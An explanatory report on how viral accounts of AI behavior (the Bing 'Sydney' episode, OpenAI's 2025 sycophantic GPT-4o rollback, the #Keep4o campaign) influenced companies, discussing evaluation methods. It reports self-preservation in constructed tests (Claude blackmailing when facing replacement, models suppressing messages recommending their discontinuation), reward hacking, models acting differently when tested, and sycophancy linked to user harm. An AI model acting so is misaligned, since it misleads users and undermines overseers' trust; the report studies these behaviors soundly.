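# How viral retellings of research on AI model behavior affect AI companies and policy

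## What is a viral retelling, and how can its effect be judged?

AI companies, outside researchers and ordinary users all publish accounts of how AI models behave. A few of these accounts spread far beyond their first readers, usually as a screenshot, a short post or a headline, and they tend to lose detail as they spread. A *retelling* is a shortened account of a finding, passed on by people who did not produce the finding. It may set off a *public outcry*, meaning that many people complain or express alarm in public within a short time. Companies and governments sometimes act soon after an outcry, but the timing alone does not show that the outcry caused the action. Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an early and well-documented case that illustrates the need for caution about this.

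### The Bing chatbot in February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. It included a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Testers soon posted strange conversations, and the software developer Simon Willison collected several on February 15 in *Bing* (Willison, 2023). In one, taken from Reddit, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and accused the user of bad intentions. In another, it told a student who had published its hidden instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

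The next day The New York Times published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* by its technology writer Kevin Roose (2023). Roose described a two-hour conversation on the evening of February 14 in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. On February 17 Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that it set the limits because very long sessions could confuse the model.

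The episode followed the same steps as most later cases. Somebody observes a behavior, somebody posts it, the press reports it, and a company or government responds. The conditions under which the behavior occurred can get lost at each step. Roose's column disclosed them, explaining that Roose deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. In the transcript, Roose brings up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self" and asks for answers as unfiltered as possible. The notorious line about stealing nuclear access codes came in reply to a question about what the chatbot would do if it could take any action at all to satisfy this imagined self. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, from March, the interviewer Lesley Stahl left out the hypothetical and told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that Sydney had "expressed a desire to steal nuclear codes".

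### Model behavior and where accounts of it come from

*Model behavior* is what an AI model tends to say or do, while capability is what it is able to do. Bing's chatbot produced text about hacking computers, but as Roose pointed out, it had no means of hacking anything. A reader who sees only the quoted text can easily mistake behavior for capability.

Developers describe both in a *system card*, the report a company publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. An older term, "model card," refers to a report on a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the system card to Meta's argument that risk arises in the whole system, from data to finished product. The contents vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found tests for deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests) in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, and studies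 of reward hacking and model welfare in Anthropic's for Claude 4.5. Across 100 model cards, however, many safety-critical categories appeared less than half the time. California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports, and a system card with the required content satisfies that duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

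Many of the most widely retold findings come from a *constructed scenario*, an artificial situation that researchers build to test whether a behavior can occur. The best-known example is the set of tests in which Claude models resorted to blackmail when facing replacement. Such a scenario does not show how often the behavior occurs in use, partly because that also depends on how often the triggering situation arises. The test measures only how often the model misbehaves in a situation the researchers chose. Suppose a model misbehaves in 80% of runs of a scenario that arises in one of every ten million real conversations. The rate in use is then eight in a hundred million, so a headline that gives only the 80% is accurate but badly misleading about how often users encounter the behavior.

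The choice of situation also matters, because researchers often have to search for one that produces misbehavior. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used 11 test environments in which a model could, for example, suppress a message recommending its own discontinuation. The first versions typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. They consider this acceptable for showing that safeguards can fail, but warn that it undermines conclusions about why a model misbehaved. If a team adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because the team tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place.

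Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their environments independently, over more than 600,000 runs on 23 models. Features that gave a model something to gain or lose, such as a threat or a conflicting goal, explained its behavior about as well as features that did not, such as an instruction to act independently. So a retelling that supplies a motive ("it wanted to survive") claims more than a single striking run can support.

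Models may also recognize that they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains why this can distort results in either direction. A model may misbehave more freely if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, or behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being examined. Test results therefore indicate how a model behaves in real use only to the extent that the scenarios are realistic, a condition that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) treats as basic to the method.

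Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires a different method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the share in actual use after release. When the rate of a type of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. An older method, which uses prompts OpenAI selected because they had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older one 54%, close to chance.

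Even the better method can be far off. It predicted that "calculator hacking", one way in which a model games its training score, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, or roughly one conversation in 2,800. Most users would never notice behavior this rare, but a product with hundreds of millions of users would still produce a great many cases. A screenshot or a constructed scenario could not have supplied the predicted rate or the actual one.

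### Triggers and responses

Retellings are commonly set off by one of three things, one of which is screenshots of a released product, like those from Bing. Their great advantage over a test is that they show something that happened in real use. But the person posting has picked the exchange out of many, may have left out earlier prompts, and could have invented it. Willison at first thought the argument about the year looked like a prank, and accepted it largely because it fitted other examples appearing at the time.

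Published test findings are the only trigger that is research in the strict sense. Others can examine their methods, although the quality varies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. It objects that many of these AI studies rest on anecdotes and lack hypotheses or control conditions, and notes that the popular press often reports them with great fanfare. It also acknowledges good work in the field and does not deny that future models may scheme.

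Readers give weight to statements by insiders, such as a safety researcher's resignation letter, because insiders have access that outsiders lack. For the same reason, outsiders can seldom check these statements. They may also be more about a company's conduct than about any model's behavior.

The later cases fall into these categories. Users prompted the withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 and started the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The blackmail story began with published tests, and the resignation post of September 2026 came from an insider. Calling all of them "viral AI research" would give the users' complaints and the resignation post the authority of research, which they do not have, though a complaint can still be right.

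Responses also differ in kind. A company may change its product, as Microsoft did when it capped chats at five turns. It may also change its stated policy or its process, for instance by adding a test that every new model must pass before release. Officials may respond with a letter, a hearing, an investigation or a bill. These responses should be judged separately because they take different amounts of effort and leave different evidence. Anyone can see a cap on chat length, but the only evidence of a new internal test may be the company's description of it.

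Most reported incidents lead to no recorded response from the company involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mainly from news reports. Only 48 had a report tagged as a response, which the database defines as an official public acknowledgment by an organization allegedly responsible for the system. This is probably an undercount, since editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and it leaves out action by governments. Even so, the count is a useful corrective, because people remember the cases where something happened next and so overestimate what press coverage usually achieves.

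### Five checks, applied to Bing

To judge whether a retelling caused a response, one can look at when the response came, whether the responder's own documents mention the retelling, what else could have caused the response at the time, what happened in similar cases that did not spread, and whether the decision was already under way before the retelling.

Timing is the first thing to check, because a response that came before a retelling cannot have resulted from it. Microsoft's cap on Bing chats came one day after Roose's column and, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023), days after the media reports, so the retellings could have caused it. But the cap also came only ten days after the launch, and Microsoft could have been responding to what it learned from its own testers in that period.

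Microsoft's written explanations for the cap do not quite agree, and none acknowledges the press. The announcement of February 17 attributed the change to testers' feedback. Four days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* described the cap as a response to "a handful of cases" of a type that internal testing would not typically find. A longer document from April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), attributed it to "conversational drift" observed during the preview. Smith came closer to acknowledging the press on CBS, where Stahl raised Roose's conversation and Smith replied that the engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours. The conversation took place on a Tuesday and the cap arrived on a Friday, so if Smith meant the cap, the 24 hours fit only if counted from the column's publication on Thursday. That suggests the column prompted the cap, but a remark in a television interview is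 weaker evidence than a written record, and companies like to present themselves as quick.

There were certainly other causes. Microsoft had usage data from the preview, which suggested that a cap would cause little disruption, since only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages. It also planned to extend access from a few thousand people to millions by the end of February, according to an article carried by SupplyChainBrain, which was reason enough to tighten controls. Roose was also not the only journalist involved. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) describes how the chatbot compared another technology reporter, O'Brien, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

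Bing also offers an unusually good comparison case, in which a report of similar behavior did not spread at first. On November 23, 2022, a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not authenticate the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier chatbot under that name in India. The post drew wide notice only around February 20, when Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, linked to it. In the meantime, Microsoft had launched the new Bing without the cap, although Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that the company had worked on such replies for months. Microsoft therefore responded to much the same behavior with quiet tuning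 when almost nobody was watching, and with a blunt public limit within days once many people were. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier case involved an older model and a smaller test.

Checking whether the decision was already under way weakens the simple story most. On Wednesday, the day before the column appeared, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* team reported in an earlier post in the company's series on the preview that sessions of 15 or more questions could go wrong, and suggested a tool for starting over. The same day, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might experiment with limiting the length of conversations. Prakash (2023), writing in Fortune early on February 17, still described limits as under consideration. So the column did not give Microsoft the idea of limiting conversations. Users' posts may have, since the Wednesday post thanked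 people for "writing and blogging" about their experience.

The checks suggest that publicity from users and several journalists probably hastened a measure Microsoft was already considering and made it stricter. The evidence does not separate the effect of the newspaper column from that of everything else published that week, so it does not support the claim that the column forced Microsoft to change Bing.

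Some users had helped bring about the cap, but complaints from testers who wanted longer chats back helped loosen it within four days. On February 21, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and by mid-March they were 15 and 150 (Endicott, 2023, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*).

The Bing episode also had an effect that nobody outside OpenAI could have seen at the time. It started a new discussion inside the company about how misaligned models might manipulate people, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) learned by interviewing more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. All five checks rely on what companies and reporters put on record, so they can miss this kind of influence for years.

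## Did public complaints cause OpenAI to withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost immediately that it praised them excessively, and on April 28 the company began a *rollback*, replacing the new version with an earlier one. There is more evidence about this decision than about Microsoft's cap on Bing chats, because OpenAI published two explanations within a week and employees later described the events to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The complaints probably caused the withdrawal, but they did much less to fix the underlying problem, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

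### How the update became sycophantic

To train its chat models, OpenAI takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Each score combines several *reward signals*, which reflect, among other things, whether the response is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

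The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two explanations, the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

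An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan, and the model can reply with honest criticism or with praise. The primary signal scores the criticism 0.8 and the praise 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favors criticism. If both count equally, criticism averages 0.6 and praise 0.7, so training favors praise, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. Training favors praise whenever the primary signal's weight is below 62.5%. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

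OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on them this way before, despite collecting them for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter explanation from April 29, describes such ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

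Another possible contributor was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new versions. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. But the wording cannot have been the whole problem, because OpenAI went on to withdraw the update after changing it. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that fine-tuning embeds sycophancy in the model itself, so new instructions cannot simply switch it off (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

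### Why the checks before release failed

OpenAI tested several candidates for the April update. It ran safety tests and what it calls offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of questions. Experienced staff talked to the models in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

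The version that did best in the A/B test was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

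The A/B test could not fill the gap because, like the new reward signal, it recorded whether users liked the replies. If training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, that flattery would have counted as a success in the test. OpenAI conceded on April 29 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

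A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH "off", too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. However, three employees said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI understated in its published account what some of its staff knew.

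OpenAI launched HH because its numbers were good, despite the unfavorable judgment of a few experts. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

### From release to rollback

Many users posted screenshots over the weekend after the release. VentureBeat (2025) reported that one ChatGPT reply called a joke business selling "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a reply defending a user who claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. It also describes ChatGPT writing affirmations that celebrated hunger for a user pretending to have an eating disorder. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduced an X post from April 27 that called the new GPT-4o the most misaligned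 model anyone had released.

Several of these users had made up the situation to see how far the model would go, so their screenshots have the same limits as constructed scenarios. But the flattery also appeared in ordinary work. Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and received increasingly extravagant praise, including "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI then confirmed that the whole update had shifted toward flattery, so in this case the screenshots reflected a general change in the model.

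The main events took nine days:

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces on X that it has improved "both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday, April 26 | The Decoder reports that Altman admits the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promises a fix. |
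| Sunday, April 27 | Complaints continue on social media. OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as expected and changes the system prompt late that night. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts the rollback, which takes about 24 hours. The Decoder reports a further post in which Altman calls the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman announces that the rollback is complete for free users and will reach paying users later in the day. OpenAI publishes its shorter explanation. |
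| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation. |

### Did the complaints cause the rollback?

Users' posts probably caused the withdrawal. The timing fits, since users complained right after the release and the first fix came on Sunday night. Most press coverage came too late to have influenced the decision. Willison (2025) wrote on April 30, after the rollback, that several journalists looking to write about the problem had contacted him. In the Bing case, by contrast, a newspaper column may have mattered a good deal.

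OpenAI's explanations only partly support the claim that public complaints caused the withdrawal. On April 29 it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". On May 2 it gave a more detailed explanation, writing that it had spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the problem was clear. "User feedback" could mean posts on X, thumbs-down ratings or both, and OpenAI counts it among its internal signals. OpenAI therefore never says in the May 2 explanation that the public outcry was the deciding factor. Altman's posts are better evidence that the outcry reached the top of the company, because he publicly conceded the complaint within about a day of the release.

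Internal data could have led to the same decision, but OpenAI has not published its usage figures from that weekend. Its usual measures had favored HH only days earlier, and there is no obvious reason why ratings and return visits would have reversed so quickly. Unless they did, the complaints were OpenAI's main new information on Sunday. The complaints were probably also easier to believe because the company's own experts on the Model Behavior team had raised similar doubts.

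The complaints could have this effect without representing most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Joanne Jang, who headed Model Behavior at OpenAI, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it useful for brainstorming, according to VentureBeat. The A/B test and the complaints may both have been accurate, with the average user slightly preferring HH's replies and a minority finding them intolerable.

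In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the emails had put the behavior "on our radar", but OpenAI did not withdraw a model. Public ridicule in April, over a related and arguably less serious problem, was followed by a rollback within days. This suggests that publicity made a difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the April update's flattery was cruder and OpenAI could easily undo an update that was only a few days old.

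OpenAI can reverse a release without a public outcry. In June 2025, it rolled back a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it did so because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In April, OpenAI had no comparable automated measure of sycophancy, so it depended on people to report it.

Little evidence suggests that OpenAI had begun a rollback before the complaints. It had started work on sycophancy tests and might have toned the model down over the following weeks anyway, but on Friday Altman was still advertising the new personality as an improvement. Users' complaints most likely forced OpenAI to immediately fix a problem it had noticed but discounted.

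### The restored version was also sycophantic

OpenAI announced on April 29 that users were back on a version with "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was GG, released in late March, and that it was also sycophantic. In a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which include GG, the one before HH. eWeek also traced the problem to the March update. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

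*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a different version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024, as the one OpenAI restored. OpenAI's release notes make this very unlikely. They list updates to GPT-4o on November 20, January 29, March 27 and April 25, and on April 29 OpenAI wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing that one update would restore the March 27 version, which matches GG, while returning to the November version would have meant undoing three. The confusion may come from the model names that software developers use. OpenAI had not yet given the March version a dated name for developers when it was released, so the November version may have been the newest one with such a name.

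The rollback therefore removed the most blatant flattery but left a milder form as the default for hundreds of millions of people. This may have been hard to notice because HH had been so much more flattering. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy that week only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later models to flatter users in ways that are harder to detect.

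Some users came to serious harm while the restored version was in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH cannot explain most of these cases, because it was in general use for only a few days and some of the conversations began earlier. The cases do not establish how much sycophancy contributed to each crisis, but they do show that the April complaints, which were largely about absurd or irritating praise, were a poor guide to how serious the problem was.

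Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, doubted that the problem was solved. On May 8, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but that this was only part of the story. He asked what such tests would have shown, and whether preventing misbehavior might be much too hard for the industry to manage. He had already told Goldman that trying to train sycophancy away might instead teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model could pass a simple test and still flatter users less obviously.

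### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its longer explanation, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to the judgment of expert testers. For some releases, it planned to let interested users try a model early in an optional "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

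OpenAI's decision to let personality problems block a launch was a substantial change in policy. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, points out that previously only tests for more serious risks could do so. But outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI follows the new policy, because the public never sees blocked launches.

The promise about announcements is easier to check, and OpenAI seems to have kept it only in part. Its 2026 release notes describe small changes in tone, such as a March change that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe" in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies. But the notes on style changes to the Instant models in February, March and May describe improvements and mention no known weaknesses in behavior.

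There is also some sign that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy when it adjusts a model's personality. When it made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that the model was too formal, it said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". A user quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The announcement gave no figures, so readers could not check the result. Still, OpenAI could not have said the same about HH, the withdrawn update, because it had no such test for it.

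Critics thought OpenAI had left the main cause in place. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the new power to block launches but objected that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward signal. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argued that a model trained on users' approval will learn to manipulate them. OpenAI's answer, on April 29, was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead of immediate reactions. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but less with flattery they continue to enjoy, because satisfied users would go on rewarding it.

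OpenAI continued to learn from user preferences after withdrawing the update. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router, the part that decides which model answers a question, partly on how often users prefer a response and partly on measured correctness. This is a more limited use of preferences than in the April update, because the router only selects a model and does not write the reply.

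### Measured sycophancy in GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported that, in early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists the same figures and marks them as preliminary. The figures come from actual use, so they avoid the main weakness of constructed scenarios, but they are relative changes. A fall of 75% could take the rate from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%.

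Outside experts also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, at least in conversations about mental health. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting problems and gave more specific advice, but that it failed to notice harmful patterns over a long conversation.

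Two studies from September 2026 suggest that long conversations remain the weak point. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a confidently mistaken user who never gives in. The simulated user asks a question containing a false assumption, then presses the tested model with a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. A run counts as a collapse if the tested model adopts the false claim as its own, or if it fails to give the correct answer at the start. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best of the four commercial models, but it still collapsed on 25% of 100 questions within 5 turns and on 65% within 25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed on 51% within 5 turns and 97% within 25. Few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns, but the results show that a short test can miss most of the failures.

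The same study offers evidence that models often give in to a false claim even when their reasoning still contains the right answer. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that stoplight sensors detect metal, but on turn 12 it agreed that they weigh cars. Its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a correction that never appeared in the reply. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position was still present in 50% to 89% of the cases they analyzed in which a model gave in.

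*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more natural conversations, each with five user messages and five replies. In one example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and insists, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate. The model fails if it gives in and agrees, but it may sympathize with the user, because *FIGS* scores empathy separately from sycophancy.

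Across 390 such scenarios, eight current models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was near the low end, at 27.4%. About a third of all failures were severe, and 94% of the failures that the study's automated judge cited came after the first reply.

Like those from other constructed scenarios, these percentages do not measure rates in real use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, and when a DeepSeek model failed on only one, they kept that one. They did not test HH or GG, so the study cannot show how much OpenAI's models have improved since April 2025. But sycophancy is still easy to provoke in leading models more than a year after OpenAI promised to test for it.

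Pulipaka and colleagues also found that a simple remedy for sycophancy can make models less empathetic. When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios that tested empathy, the share in which the model ignored, misrepresented or overrode what the user had shared rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy lowered GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 8.2% without making it less warm, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

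## What happened when users campaigned to keep GPT-4o?

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o along with seven other older models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no notice period. Although users had complained in April that GPT-4o flattered them too much, its removal led to protests on Reddit and, under the hashtag #Keep4o, on X. About a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring the model back, and paying users kept it until February 2026.

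OpenAI reversed a product decision within days of this outcry and credited the users in its documents, which is unusually clear evidence that the outcry caused the reversal.

### What OpenAI restored, and for whom

OpenAI removed the old models to simplify ChatGPT. The model menu was notoriously confusing, and GPT-5's router was supposed to choose for users instead. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other programs to OpenAI's models.

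When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it put the model "back in the model picker for all paid users by default", according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*. This meant that GPT-4o appeared in the menu without the user having to change a setting, but GPT-5 still answered unless the user picked something else. The headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* suggests instead that GPT-4o replaced GPT-5 as the standard model for subscribers. Keeman and Keeman (2026) also write in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* that OpenAI restored it "as the default for paying users". Both claims probably come from a misreading of Altman's announcement.

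OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back in stages. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* describes an interim step over the first weekend, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the final dates for business customers.

| From | Who could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Nobody whose consumer account had received GPT-5 |
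| August 9–10, 2025 | Plus subscribers ($20 a month) who switched on "show legacy models" |
| August 12, 2025 | All paying users |
| February 13, 2026 | Only Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, and only inside custom versions of ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Nobody |

Free users never got the model back.

The complaints almost certainly caused this reversal. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it brought GPT-4o back after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users". Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Geek News Central's *OpenAI Adds GPT-5 Auto, Fast, And Thinking Settings To ChatGPT’s Model Picker* (2025). Nothing suggests that OpenAI had planned to restore the model anyway.

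A temporary fault on launch day probably added to users' anger. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman explained that the router had broken for part of August 7, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" than it was. Cost limited which models users got back. OpenAI returned several other old models to paying users on August 12, but it kept GPT-4.5 for subscribers on the $200 Pro plan because it needed so many chips.

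### From warmer personalities to retirement

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, releasing a version on August 15 that added small acknowledgements such as "Good question". BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that Altman had promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". GPT-5.1 followed on November 12 with a more conversational style and a revised set of tones, including Friendly, Candid and Quirky. From December 19, users could adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use separately. OpenAI later credited feedback from GPT-4o's users with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it was explaining why GPT-4o was no longer needed, so it had an interest in presenting the new models as a response to those users.

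During the same months, OpenAI reduced users' control over emotional conversations. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In October, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Subscribers could now choose a friendlier tone, but another model might replace GPT-4o when a conversation became personal.

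On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Altman had promised the previous August that "if we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. OpenAI retired two other old models later in 2026, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

The company's main justification was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI did not say which users the percentage was based on. If it included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, it understated the model's popularity among those who could. For example, if one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. That would still be a small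 minority, partly because OpenAI had restricted the model to paid plans and made newer models the default.

Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI had announced no changes. But Wu found that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest remaining fixed version was from November 2024, so developers could no longer use the later GPT-4o that many ChatGPT users had known.

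The campaign was still active in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes many supporters joining a Reddit question-and-answer session with Altman. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it at their own expense. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API as well on January 14, 2027.

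### What the campaigners objected to

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the August protest by collecting 1,482 public English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag that 381 accounts wrote on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers sorted the posts by the complaints they contained. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% expressed practical dependence on it. These figures include the 6% that expressed both. Most posts, 59%, fit none of the study's ten categories.

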